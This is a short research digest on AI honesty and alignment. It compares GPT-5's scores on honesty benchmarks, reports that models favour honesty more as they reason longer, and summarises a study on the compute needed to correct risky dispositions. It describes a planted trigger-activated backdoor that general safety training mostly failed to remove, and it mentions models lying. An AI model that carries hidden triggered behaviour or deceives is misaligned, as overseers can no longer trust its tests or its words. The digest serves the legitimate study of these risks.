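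In a Dutch evaluation of models for government use, *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5 had the highest score for factual accuracy and the lowest for honesty. But Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-5 did well on MASK, another honesty test. The results may differ because of the language used, or because the two tests measure different kinds of honesty.

Yuan and colleagues found that models generally recommended honesty more often the longer they reasoned about a dilemma, even though more time to think might be expected to help a model plan a lie. The researchers contrast this with studies in which people became less honest when they had time to deliberate. Other experiments, however, have found that people cheat more when hurried.

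In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) studied how much training it takes to correct models of different sizes. In tests on the Qwen2.5 family, the computing power needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew roughly as the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) to the power of 0.48. At that rate, the largest model, with 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, needs about 11 times as much computing power. Correcting false answers took slightly less computing power in larger models. On these measures, larger models needed less computing power to correct relative to their size, but this doesn't mean they were more honest to begin with.

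Canale also planted a hidden behaviour that appeared only in response to a trigger. When the trigger was known, training on 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour, but general safety training that didn't target the trigger failed to remove the behaviour at four of the five model sizes. A model can therefore behave well in every ordinary test and still have a disposition that nobody has thought to test for.
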